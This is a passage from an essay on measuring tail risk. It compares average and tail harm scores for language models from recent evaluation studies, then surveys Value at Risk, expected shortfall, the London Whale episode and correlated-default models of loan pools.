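Better statistics might not have prevented the refinery disaster. BP already counted its losses of containment, and its own staff had warned of a disaster. The CSB also blamed budget cuts, equipment in disrepair and inadequate training. But executives who treated the injury rate as a summary of safety had a reason not to look at the other figures, and more data on injuries would only have made them more confident.

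### Average and tail in 11 language models

At Texas City, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Language models offer a chance to check how often an average and a tail measure disagree when both come from the same test. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models. Three AI judges scored each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The study combined a reply's four scores, h₁ to h₄, into one log-risk:

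L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

This formula gives extra weight to severe harm. A reply that scores 0.1 on all four hazards gets 0.42, while one that scores 0.9 on bias and 0 on the rest gets 2.30. The study then calculated each model's mean log-risk over all prompts and its CVaR, which here is the mean log-risk over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). Lower is better on both. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

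| Model | Mean | CVaR | Share of total log-risk from the worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher CVaR, so a buyer who cared most about the worst replies would rank Claude above Gemini. This is the only one of the 55 pairs whose order changes. The difference in CVaR may be chance, because the 95% intervals overlap, running from 3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini and from 3.30 to 4.25 for Claude.

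The paper's main results don't support the stronger claim in its abstract, that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails. In those results, whenever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. The two models in the paper's example of a "decision flip", gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, rank in the same order on both measures.

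SHARP therefore gives fairly good support for ranking models by their average, at least on a test like this one. I would expect less agreement for rarer failures, since the worst 45 of 901 provocative prompts are far less rare than one use in a million. However, the last column of the table shows that the safest model on average has more than half its log-risk in its worst 5% of prompts, compared with about a fifth for the riskiest. As models improve, the average may therefore leave out more of what matters about the remaining harm.

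Abhishek and colleagues stress that their scores are not probabilities of real harm. A hospital therefore can't conclude that a model with a CVaR of 3.8 is twice as dangerous as one with a CVaR of 1.9. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, although leaving out any one judge changed the ranking little or not at all. A model can also score well just by refusing to answer. The prompts were mostly in English and Western in outlook, and the study tested only one reply per prompt.

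### Making a rare failure common

Asking a model the same question many times reveals failures that a single answer would miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without any tricks to get past their safeguards. When they answered each request once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same score, with harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

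Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the study uses importance sampling, a standard way to estimate rare events. The researchers first make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They collect answers from the copy, and a judge marks each one as harmful or not. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

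estimated rate = average of [P(answer from original) / P(answer from copy)] × harmful

Each answer is scored 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the copy is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

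The method works only if the copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the copy almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which companies that buy a closed model don't have, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimate.

It also estimates the risk of one particular request, and small changes in wording can greatly change that risk. For Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but one paraphrase raised it to 19%.

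Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that doesn't need weights. They generate artificial prompts, keep those with the most extreme replies, and search near them for prompts with even more extreme replies. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second and a tenth of those pass the third, the probability of passing all three is one in 1,000. The method took as few as 200 evaluations. But so far they have applied it only to very long and repetitive replies, and the probabilities apply to artificial prompts, not to the prompts of real users.

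### Extrapolating from the worst results

Another approach estimates the risk from untested prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply, even if no harmful reply appears. It then tracks how quickly the highest of these chances rises as the number of prompts grows.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁸ of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of 10⁻², or 1%, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a chance of 10%. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from 1,000 tests that all looked fine.

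Jones and colleagues transform each chance p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. Across their tests of dangerous chemical and biological requests, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

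A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a board, but the forecast is still much better than assuming that a clean test means zero risk. With only ten points, one unusual prompt can change the slope of the line. The forecast also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies, and that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

### Inputs that the tests lack

A test set may miss rare failures even if its prompts come from the same distribution as real ones. Suppose one real prompt in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that makes a model fail 10% of the time, and the model never fails on any other prompt. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the unusual kind, in which case its highest scores contain no information about the danger.

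*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this can make the straight-line forecast far too low, as can a tail heavier than exponential. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models. If common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can correct this error.

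Their solution is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, use the test set to forecast the worst results in the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, and the model also became much less likely to leak the password.

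A model could become predictable by becoming reliably bad. In an early version of the method without safeguards, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a prompt's risk score. A model might also learn to leak the password later in its reply, beyond the part the score measures, but the researchers checked longer replies and found no leaks after training.

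The larger limitation is that the training collection must already contain the rare kind of prompt. The method would help a developer who has a huge stock of prompts and needs to make many forecasts from small tests, but it offers much less protection against attacks nobody has thought of yet. The researchers also trained only models with up to eight billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks.

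Developers with enough users can draw their tests from real conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using a uniform sample of real traffic to predict how often each of three new GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. The predictions beat estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. Sampling real traffic reduces the mismatch between tests and use, but the rule of three still applies. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a sample of a million would contain one such failure on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

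## Value at Risk and the losses beyond it

Banks had to summarize many risks in one number long before they used AI models. Most settled on Value at Risk (VaR), which is taken from the tail of the loss distribution instead of the middle. To calculate its total VaR, a bank also has to estimate how its trading desks' losses move together, so it can't just average the desks' VaRs. In both respects, VaR is a better summary than an average of risk grades. But it stays the same no matter how large the losses beyond it are.

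### How executives came to read one number a day

In 1980, after large swings in interest rates, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed how much capital securities firms had to hold against their investments. The capital now had to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses a firm might suffer during the 30 days that liquidating the firm could take. Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, calls this a rudimentary value-at-risk (VaR) measure, although the SEC described it in older stock-exchange vocabulary. Firms soon adapted the calculation for their own use.

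Banks needed a common measure of risk because each trading desk had its own. An oil desk knew how much it would lose if crude fell by a dollar, and a currency desk knew the same about the yen, but nobody could add the two figures. Dennis Weatherstone, who became chairman of JPMorgan around 1990, had run its foreign-exchange desk and was known as an expert on risk. According to *Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009), he quickly realised that he understood far less about the firm's overall risk than he needed to. He asked for a report on it, which reached him at 4:15 each afternoon, soon after the markets closed. Its main figure was an estimate of how much the whole bank might lose by the next day.

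JPMorgan gave away its method and data in October 1994 under the name RiskMetrics. In a survey that year, 43% of derivatives dealers already used some form of VaR, and another 37% planned to by the end of 1995. Then the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, made the number matter to people outside the risk department. From the end of 1997, its 1996 rules let a bank use its own VaR model to work out how much capital to hold against trading losses:

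capital = the larger of yesterday's VaR and k × (average VaR over the last 60 trading days)

The VaR in this formula covers ten days at 99% confidence. To test the model, supervisors count the days in the past 250 on which the bank lost more than its one-day VaR. The multiplier k stays at its minimum of 3 if there were four such days or fewer, and rises to 4 if there were ten or more. Even so, a bank with a lower VaR could generally hold less capital, so its traders and executives now had a financial reason to want a low VaR.

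### What VaR measures

For a loss L and a confidence level α, such as 99%, the definition is:

VaR at level α = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

VaR is the same quantile as in the line-up of 100 possible years. A common way to estimate it is to apply the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days to today's portfolio and sort the resulting losses. The 99% VaR is the sixth-largest loss, because five days had larger losses and 494 had smaller ones.

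RiskMetrics used a quicker method. It assumed that losses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and estimated its standard deviation σ from recent prices. The 95% VaR is then about 1.65σ, and the 99% VaR about 2.33σ. Two desks with VaRs of V₁ and V₂ and a correlation of r between their losses have a combined VaR of:

√(V₁² + V₂² + 2rV₁V₂)

Desks with VaRs of $30 million and $40 million therefore have a combined VaR of $50 million if their losses are uncorrelated, and $70 million if they always move together.

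Even if a daily 99% VaR is perfectly accurate, losses will exceed it on two or three trading days a year, so it is wrong to describe VaR as the most a bank can lose, as people sometimes do. Nocera gives the example of a portfolio with a VaR of $50 million. A loss above that amount could be $51 million, or it could be billions and put the firm out of business. In the earlier line-up of years, the 95% and 99% VaRs are both £1 million, and they would still be £1 million if the worst year cost £41 billion instead of £41 million.

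A trader can exploit this. Suppose a contract brings in £100,000 now but has a 0.9% chance of costing £100 million. It loses £800,000 on average. But the chance of the large loss is less than 1%, so the contract's 99% VaR is minus £100,000, and a risk report would show it as safer than holding nothing.

### Two loans and a missing risk

VaR can also go wrong when a bank combines loans. Suppose two loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. Assume they are independent, although real borrowers often default together.

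Each loan has a 96% chance of losing nothing. This is above 95%, so its 95% VaR is 0. The chance that neither loan loses anything is 0.96² = 92.16%, which is below 95%, and the chance that the pair loses 100 or less is 1 − 0.04² = 99.84%. A bank that holds both loans therefore has a 95% VaR of 100, even though each loan on its own has a VaR of 0.

Risk measurers say that VaR is not subadditive, which means that the measured risk of a whole can exceed the sum of the measured risks of its parts. Expected shortfall (ES) doesn't have this problem. It is the average loss over the worst stated share of outcomes, the same measure that the SHARP study of 11 language models called CVaR. In terms of VaR, it is the average of the VaRs at every level above α:

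ES at level α = (1 / (1 − α)) × ∫ VaR at level u, for u from α to 1

For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 4% in which it loses 100 and 1% in which it loses nothing. Its 95% ES is therefore (4% × 100 + 1% × 0) / 5% = 80. For the pair, both loans fail in 0.16% of outcomes, for a loss of 200. In the other 4.84% of the worst 5%, one loan fails, for a loss of 100. The pair's 95% ES is therefore (0.16% × 200 + 4.84% × 100) / 5% = 103.2.

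| What the bank holds | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Two separate loans of 100 | 100 | 103.2 |
| One loan of 200 | 0 | 160 |

A bank would lend 200 to one borrower if it wanted a low VaR, but split the money between two if it wanted a low ES. In the talk abstract *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath criticizes VaR because it can discourage diversification in this way and because it doesn't let a firm divide a risk limit among its activities. With the two loans above, if the bank gave each of two desks a VaR limit of 10, each desk could hold one loan without using any of its limit, but the bank as a whole would have a VaR of 100.

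The failure depends on the confidence level. At 99%, each loan has a VaR of 100 and so does the pair, well below the sum of 200. For a 99% VaR to fail in the same way, each loan would need a default probability just under 1%, and banks hold plenty of loans that are about that safe. The problem is smaller for many ordinary trading portfolios. Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2013) found in *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* that VaR is usually subadditive far enough into the tail, unless the tail is so heavy that the average loss is infinite. That finding applies poorly to risks with a small chance of a large, fixed loss. A severe AI failure is probably closer to the loans than to a portfolio of shares.

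### The four axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) makes the standard case against VaR. It proposes four properties that a risk measure should have and calls a measure with all four "coherent". In the versions below, X and Y are losses and ρ is the risk measure.

- Monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: ρ(X − c) = ρ(X) − c, so setting aside an amount of cash c lowers the risk by c.
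- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for any positive k, so doubling a position doubles its risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR has every property except subadditivity, and ES has all four. Hardly anyone disputes monotonicity, but the others have critics.

The usual objection to positive homogeneity is that large positions are harder to sell. A bank that has to sell ten times as many bonds in a hurry will push the price down and lose more than ten times as much. Some later theorists therefore replaced homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker requirement called convexity, which says that the risk of a mixture of two positions is never greater than the weighted average of their risks.

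Translation invariance makes sense only if cash can cancel a loss. A reserve of £1 million makes up for £1 million of fraud, but it doesn't undo an injury or recover the house someone missed out on because they were wrongly refused a loan. The axiom therefore has no obvious meaning if an organisation measures harm in injuries or wrongful refusals.

Critics of subadditivity argue that combining two businesses can increase risk. Suppose two companies with the same owner have £50 million of capital each, and one of them loses £120 million. If they are legally separate, the owner loses £50 million and the other company survives. If they have merged, the loss uses up all £100 million and destroys both. But the merger leaves the failed company's lenders better off, and a regulator has to consider them too. The objection matters less for the AI models of a single organisation, which seldom have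 separate capital. A more relevant problem is that the axiom covers only the sum of the separate losses, X + Y. If one AI system drafts payments and another approves them, they could together cause a loss that neither would have caused alone, and X + Y would then understate the total loss.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that any coherent measure is equivalent to choosing a set of scenarios, each with its own probabilities, calculating the average loss in each one and reporting the highest. For a 95% ES, the set contains every scenario that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as in the original estimate. In the loan example, the worst such scenario raises the chance of default from 4% to 80%, so the average loss is 80% of 100, which matches the ES of 80. A board can therefore read an ES figure as the average loss if the bank had badly underestimated the chance of its worst outcomes.

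### Critics and defenders

In 2001, Danielsson, Embrechts and colleagues responded to the Basel Committee's planned rules with *An Academic Response to Basel II*. They objected that VaR models underestimate how often different assets suffer extreme losses together, and that the committee had chosen a poor measure when better ones were available. They also argued that VaR could itself cause crashes because many banks act on it at once. When prices start to swing, every bank's VaR rises. Banks that have reached their limits sell, their sales push prices down further, and VaR rises again.

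Defenders replied that critics had no workable alternative. If capital requirements didn't respond to market conditions, banks could take large positions in whatever the rules required too little capital for. The 1996 formula also dampens the spiral because it averages VaR over 60 days. If a bank's VaR doubled overnight after 60 steady days, its required capital would rise by less than 2% the next day. This is a good answer for capital requirements, but it doesn't cover a bank's internal trading limits, which usually apply to the daily figure.

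Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, goes much further and calls VaR "a fraud". Nocera describes a lecture in which Taleb showed a trade that made small, steady profits and then one enormous loss. Taleb argues that the greatest risks are the ones nobody has seen and so nobody can measure, and that a number that leaves them out makes people bolder. The data used before the 2008 crisis support at least part of this. A risk consultant told Nocera that 2005 and 2006, the height of the US housing boom, were a poor guide to 2007 and 2008. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the models had generally used data from two decades of euphoria.

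Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a well-known textbook on VaR, debated Taleb in print in 1997. He argued that VaR is supposed to estimate the range of ordinary gains and losses, and that firms should use stress tests for the worst losses. Jorion had also written a book about Orange County in California, which went bankrupt in 1994 after its investment fund lost about $1.6 billion. The local officials who put public money into the fund had no risk figure at all, and Jorion thought they would have asked harder questions if they had seen its VaR, even though VaR is a flawed number.

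One risk manager told Taleb that VaR is like an altimeter, which has errors that pilots learn to allow for. Taleb answered that altimeter errors follow a bell curve, while nobody knows how large the errors in VaR can be. Each seems right about a different kind of loss. A bank's losses exceed its VaR two or three times a year, and the bank can check whether that is about as often as expected, so VaR is a disciplined estimate of losses on ordinary bad days. But this check can't show how large the losses could be on exceptional days.

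Goldman Sachs offers an example of using VaR carefully. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money ten days in a row. The losses were small, but the firm called about 15 people together for three hours to review every trading position, the VaR figures and the other risk models. They decided to cut the firm's exposure to mortgages, and Goldman avoided much of the damage that its rivals suffered the following summer. But the firm first noticed the problem in its daily record of profits and losses, and the people in the meeting had the full list of positions as well as the VaR figures.

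### Basel changes the measure

After the crisis, the Basel Committee accepted that VaR captured tail risk poorly. It proposed switching to ES in 2012 and adopted the change in January 2016, as part of a larger reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). For banks that use their own models, a 97.5% ES replaced the 99% VaR.

The odd-looking level keeps the two measures close in ordinary conditions. With a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% ES is 2.34. They separate when the tail is heavy. For the two kinds of failure cost compared earlier, both with an average of £1,000, the figures are:

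| | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | £4,600 | £7,200 |
| 97.5% ES | £4,700 | £11,700 |

The reform also limits how much a bank can gain from diversification. A bank calculates ES once for all its modelled risks together, then separately for each class of risk, such as interest rates or shares, and adds up the separate figures. The requirement is based on the average of the combined figure and the sum, so spreading risk across classes lowers it by only half as much as the bank's model estimates.

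Ten years later, the rules are still unsettled in several major markets. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the American proposal contained no deadline. The UK was reviewing the American and European proposals before finalising its own rules on internal models (Devasabai, 2026, *BoE’s Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*). The European Commission planned permanent changes so that EU banks could compete on level terms with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). It hadn't finished them by 3 December, when Wilkes (2026) reported that the final version would probably drop the standardised rebate (*EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

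Even where the rules apply, a bank can avoid ES by using the regulators' standardised approach, which relies on set formulas instead of the bank's own model. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both did so. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that temporary relief in June did little to encourage European banks to use internal models. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect the wider reform to increase the use of internal models only slightly. ES, Basel's best-known correction to VaR, may therefore end up determining the capital of rather few trading desks.

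### What expected shortfall costs

ES needs more information about the tail than VaR does. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5% is about six days, and the average of six losses is not very stable. Yamai and Yoshiba (2005), in *Value-at-Risk versus Expected Shortfall*, found that with heavy tails, ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. A bank can partly make up for a small sample with simulated losses, but it then has to trust the simulation. An organisation with only three recorded AI incidents has much less to work with, and its ES would depend almost entirely on its assumptions.

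ES is also sensitive to single observations. Suppose the six largest losses in 100 days are 14, 13, 12, 11, 10 and 9. The 95% VaR is 9 and the 95% ES, the average of the top five, is 12. If the largest loss had been 140, the VaR would still be 9, but the ES would be 37.2. *Robustness and Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Measurement Procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) showed that when a bank estimates risk directly from past losses, its risk measure can't be both subadditive and robust. Robust here means that a small change in the data never causes a large change in the estimate.

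This counts against ES if the 140 is a typing error, such as an extra zero, because VaR then gives the better answer. But if the bank really lost 140, VaR leaves out the most important event of the year. ES is also generally more robust in another way. Embrechts, Wang and Wang (2015), in *Aggregation-Robustness and Model Uncertainty of Regulatory Risk Measures*, found that when a bank knows each separate risk but not how the risks are linked, the range of possible values is generally wider for VaR than for ES.

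The hardest objection to ES concerns testing. Forecasters often compare models with a scoring rule, which penalizes each forecast once the outcome is known. Squared error works for forecasts of the average because the true average has the lowest expected penalty. A similar rule exists for VaR, but Gneiting (2011) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that none exists for ES, meaning that ES is not "elicitable".

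The loan example shows why. One loan has a 95% ES of 80, and so does a certain loss of 80. If a scoring rule for ES existed, a forecast of 80 would have the lowest expected penalty in both cases. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two the bank faces, the expected penalty of any forecast is the average of its expected penalties in the two cases, so 80 would still be the best forecast. But the bank now has a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 80, so its 95% ES is (2% × 100 + 3% × 80) / 5% = 88. The rule would favor the wrong forecast, so no such rule can exist.

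In *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Szekely (2014) showed how to backtest ES, meaning check it against actual results, which some people had concluded was impossible. They argued that scoring rules are for comparing models and that checking a single model doesn't require one. One of their tests adds up the losses on days when the loss exceeded VaR. If a bank forecast a 97.5% ES of £10 million every day for 250 days, the expected total is 250 × 2.5% × £10 million = £62.5 million. An actual total of £90 million would suggest that the forecasts were too low, but with only about six days in the sum, bad luck could also explain it. In *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, Fissler and Ziegel (2016) then showed that a scoring rule does exist for VaR and ES when they are forecast as a pair.

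Backtesting expected shortfall (ES) is possible but harder than backtesting VaR, and the Basel Committee didn't attempt it. Its rules use ES to set capital and VaR to check the models. A trading desk can't use its own model if its losses exceed the 99% VaR on more than 12 days in a year, or the 97.5% VaR on more than 30. A model could pass this check and still greatly underestimate the size of the worst losses.

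### The London Whale

All these arguments assume that people are trying to measure risk accurately. When VaR is also a limit, people can stay under it by changing how they calculate it. JPMorgan, the bank that had made VaR famous, provided the best-documented example in 2012. The figures come mostly from reports by the bank's own task force (January 2013) and a US Senate subcommittee (March 2013).

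The losses arose in the bank's chief investment office, which invested surplus deposits. The office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders called the man who ran the trades the London Whale because his positions were so big. In January 2012 the portfolio's growth pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for several days in a row. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the investment office waited for approval of a new VaR model.

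The new model took effect on 30 January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, even though the traders kept adding to the portfolio. Its net size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. On 10 April the portfolio lost about $400 million. Three days later the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model, corrected the figure to $129 million and announced a loss of about $2 billion, which eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

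Part of the fall in VaR came from a spreadsheet mistake, as Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) reported. Staff ran the new model by copying and pasting figures between spreadsheets. One formula for the relative change in a rate should have divided the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct result was 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the volatility in that part of the calculation.

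ES would not have helped with this mistake. If a model halves every price change, it roughly halves every loss, including those in the tail, so ES falls by about half too. Better model checks might have caught the error, and somebody could have asked why the reported risk had halved while the positions were growing.

*JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported that experts disagreed about whether VaR contributed to the losses. One argument against blaming VaR is that a one-day 95% VaR does not forecast what a huge, hard-to-sell position could lose over several months. But the VaR limit had worked in January, when it drew attention to a portfolio that was growing too fast, and the new model then removed that warning.

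The bank had other warnings besides VaR. Between January and April, the investment office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times. Another measure, which estimated losses over a year at the 99.9% level, indicated early in 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed the figure as "garbage".

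## Correlated defaults and the rating of loan pools

The value of the London Whale's portfolio depended partly on how many companies seemed likely to default at once. A bank with a large pool of loans faces a simpler version of the same question. Suppose it has thousands of equal loans, each with a 1% chance of defaulting within a year. Links between the borrowers don't change the average default rate of 1%, just as they didn't change the expected number of failures in portfolios A and B. But they do change how much the rate varies from year to year. If the borrowers are independent, about 1% default every year. If a recession can bankrupt many of them together, fewer than 1% default in most years and far more default in an occasional bad year.

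### One shared factor

The best-known model of this effect comes from a memo that Oldrich Vasicek wrote in 1987. Vasicek (1991), in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution*, gave the result for a very large pool, and Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, derived it in full. In the model, a borrower defaults if its assets end up worth less than it owes. Vasicek converts each borrower's asset value into a score X on the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and splits the score in two:

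Xᵢ = √ρ × Y + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

Y is a factor that all the borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ is borrower i's own luck. Both follow the standard bell curve and are independent. The asset correlation ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. Borrower i defaults if their score, Xᵢ, falls below N⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of default and N is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 1%, that threshold is −2.33. Each score follows the same bell curve whatever ρ is, so each borrower's chance of default and the pool's average default rate both stay at 1%.

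The next step is to hold the economy fixed. For a given Y, a borrower defaults only if its own luck is bad enough, which happens with probability:

p(Y) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Y) / √(1 − ρ) )

With Y fixed, only each borrower's own luck varies. This averages out in a very large pool, so the share of loans that default is almost exactly p(Y). In the worst year in 1,000, Y is −3.09. If ρ is 0.2, the expression inside the outer brackets is (−2.326 + 0.447 × 3.09) / 0.894 = −1.056, and 14.6% of the loans default.

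| Asset correlation | Average default rate | Default rate in the middle year | Default rate exceeded in one year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.12 | 1% | 0.66% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.46% | 14.6% |
| 0.4 | 1% | 0.13% | 31.6% |

As the correlation between defaults rises, the median year has fewer defaults and the worst year has many more. At a correlation of 0.2, the default rate is below average in 71% of years, so a lender with only ten years of records could easily conclude that its loans are safer than they are.

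Two common shortcuts understate the risk of many loans defaulting together. One is to assume that default rates follow a bell curve. At an asset correlation of 0.4, the default rate has a standard deviation of 2.77 percentage points, and a bell curve with that spread would put the one-in-1,000 rate at about 9.6%, less than a third of the correct figure. The other is to rely on the correlation between the defaults themselves, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. That correlation is only about 0.08, which can wrongly suggest that the risk is small.

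The formula assumes that every loan has the same default probability and every pair of borrowers the same correlation. Real loans vary, but Vasicek found that the formula fitted the tail reasonably well when he simulated an actual bank's 479 loans using fourteen common factors. In a small pool, the borrowers' individual risks don't fully average out. Replacing ρ with ρ + (1 − ρ)/n roughly corrects for this in a pool of n equal loans. For 20 loans, a correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.24, and the one-in-1,000 rate rises from 14.6% to 17.6%. *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk* spells out a more serious assumption, that the lender knows the true default probability.

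### Correlation and tail dependence

Correlation describes how closely two quantities move together over their whole range. Two pairs of losses can have the same correlation and behave quite differently in the worst cases, as Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann warned in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), which they first circulated in 1999. Tail dependence measures the worst cases directly:

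λ = the limit, as q approaches 100%, of P(B's loss exceeds its q quantile, given that A's loss exceeds its q quantile)

If λ is zero, the chance that an extreme loss on A comes with an equally extreme loss on B falls toward zero as we go further into the tail. If λ is 0.6, that chance levels off at about 60%.

Statisticians model such links with a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. The Gaussian copula links them as a multivariate bell curve does, while the Gumbel copula ties large values together more tightly. In *The Devil Is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) drew 5,000 pairs of values from each, with the same separate distributions and a correlation of about 0.7. Both values exceeded 2 standard deviations in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. Both exceeded 3 standard deviations in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs.

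Those counts are small, but the chances can also be calculated from the formulas. For the same two copulas, the table gives the chance that B's loss is as extreme as A's.

| A's loss is among its worst | Gaussian | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 59% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 59% |
| 1 in a million | 4% | 59% |
| Limit | 0% | 59% |

To see why the Gaussian column shrinks, suppose A's loss is t standard deviations above its average. With a correlation of 0.7, B's loss is on average 0.7t above its own, with a standard deviation of 0.71. For B's loss to be as extreme as A's, it must be 0.3t higher than expected. When t is 2, that gap is 0.6, less than one standard deviation, and B's loss often exceeds it by chance. When t is 10, the gap is 3, more than four standard deviations. The gap grows with t while the standard deviation stays the same, so B's loss becomes less likely to match A's.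 Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that the same thing happens at any correlation below 1. Embrechts's *Four Theorems and a Financial Crisis* includes this result as one of its four theorems.

Under the Gaussian copula, when one loss reaches the one-in-a-million level, the other does too 4% of the time, compared with 0.0001% if the losses were independent. But the link the copula assumes weakens as losses become more extreme, and a risk manager worries most about extreme losses.

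In 2000, David X. Li proposed using copulas to value pools of credit. His method takes each loan's distribution of time until default, F₁, F₂ and so on, and joins them:

P(T₁ ≤ t₁, …, Tₙ ≤ tₙ) = C(F₁(t₁), …, Fₙ(tₙ))

Any copula could serve as C. Li used the Gaussian as an example, and it became the industry standard, usually with a single shared factor like Vasicek's. In *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, MacKenzie and Spears (2014) count Vasicek's model as the first Gaussian copula in finance, although he hadn't described it that way. Li had a chance to hear about the problem in March 1999, when Embrechts gave a talk at Columbia University based on the work with McNeil and Straumann. Li approached him during the coffee break to discuss using copulas for the new credit products.

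### How risky loans became AAA securities

The new products included collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by a pool of loans, bonds or mortgages. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains them with two bonds that each pay $1 but have a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. An investor who bought an equal share of both would get their average risk. A bank can instead sell two unequal claims on the pair, called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior tranche fails only if both do.

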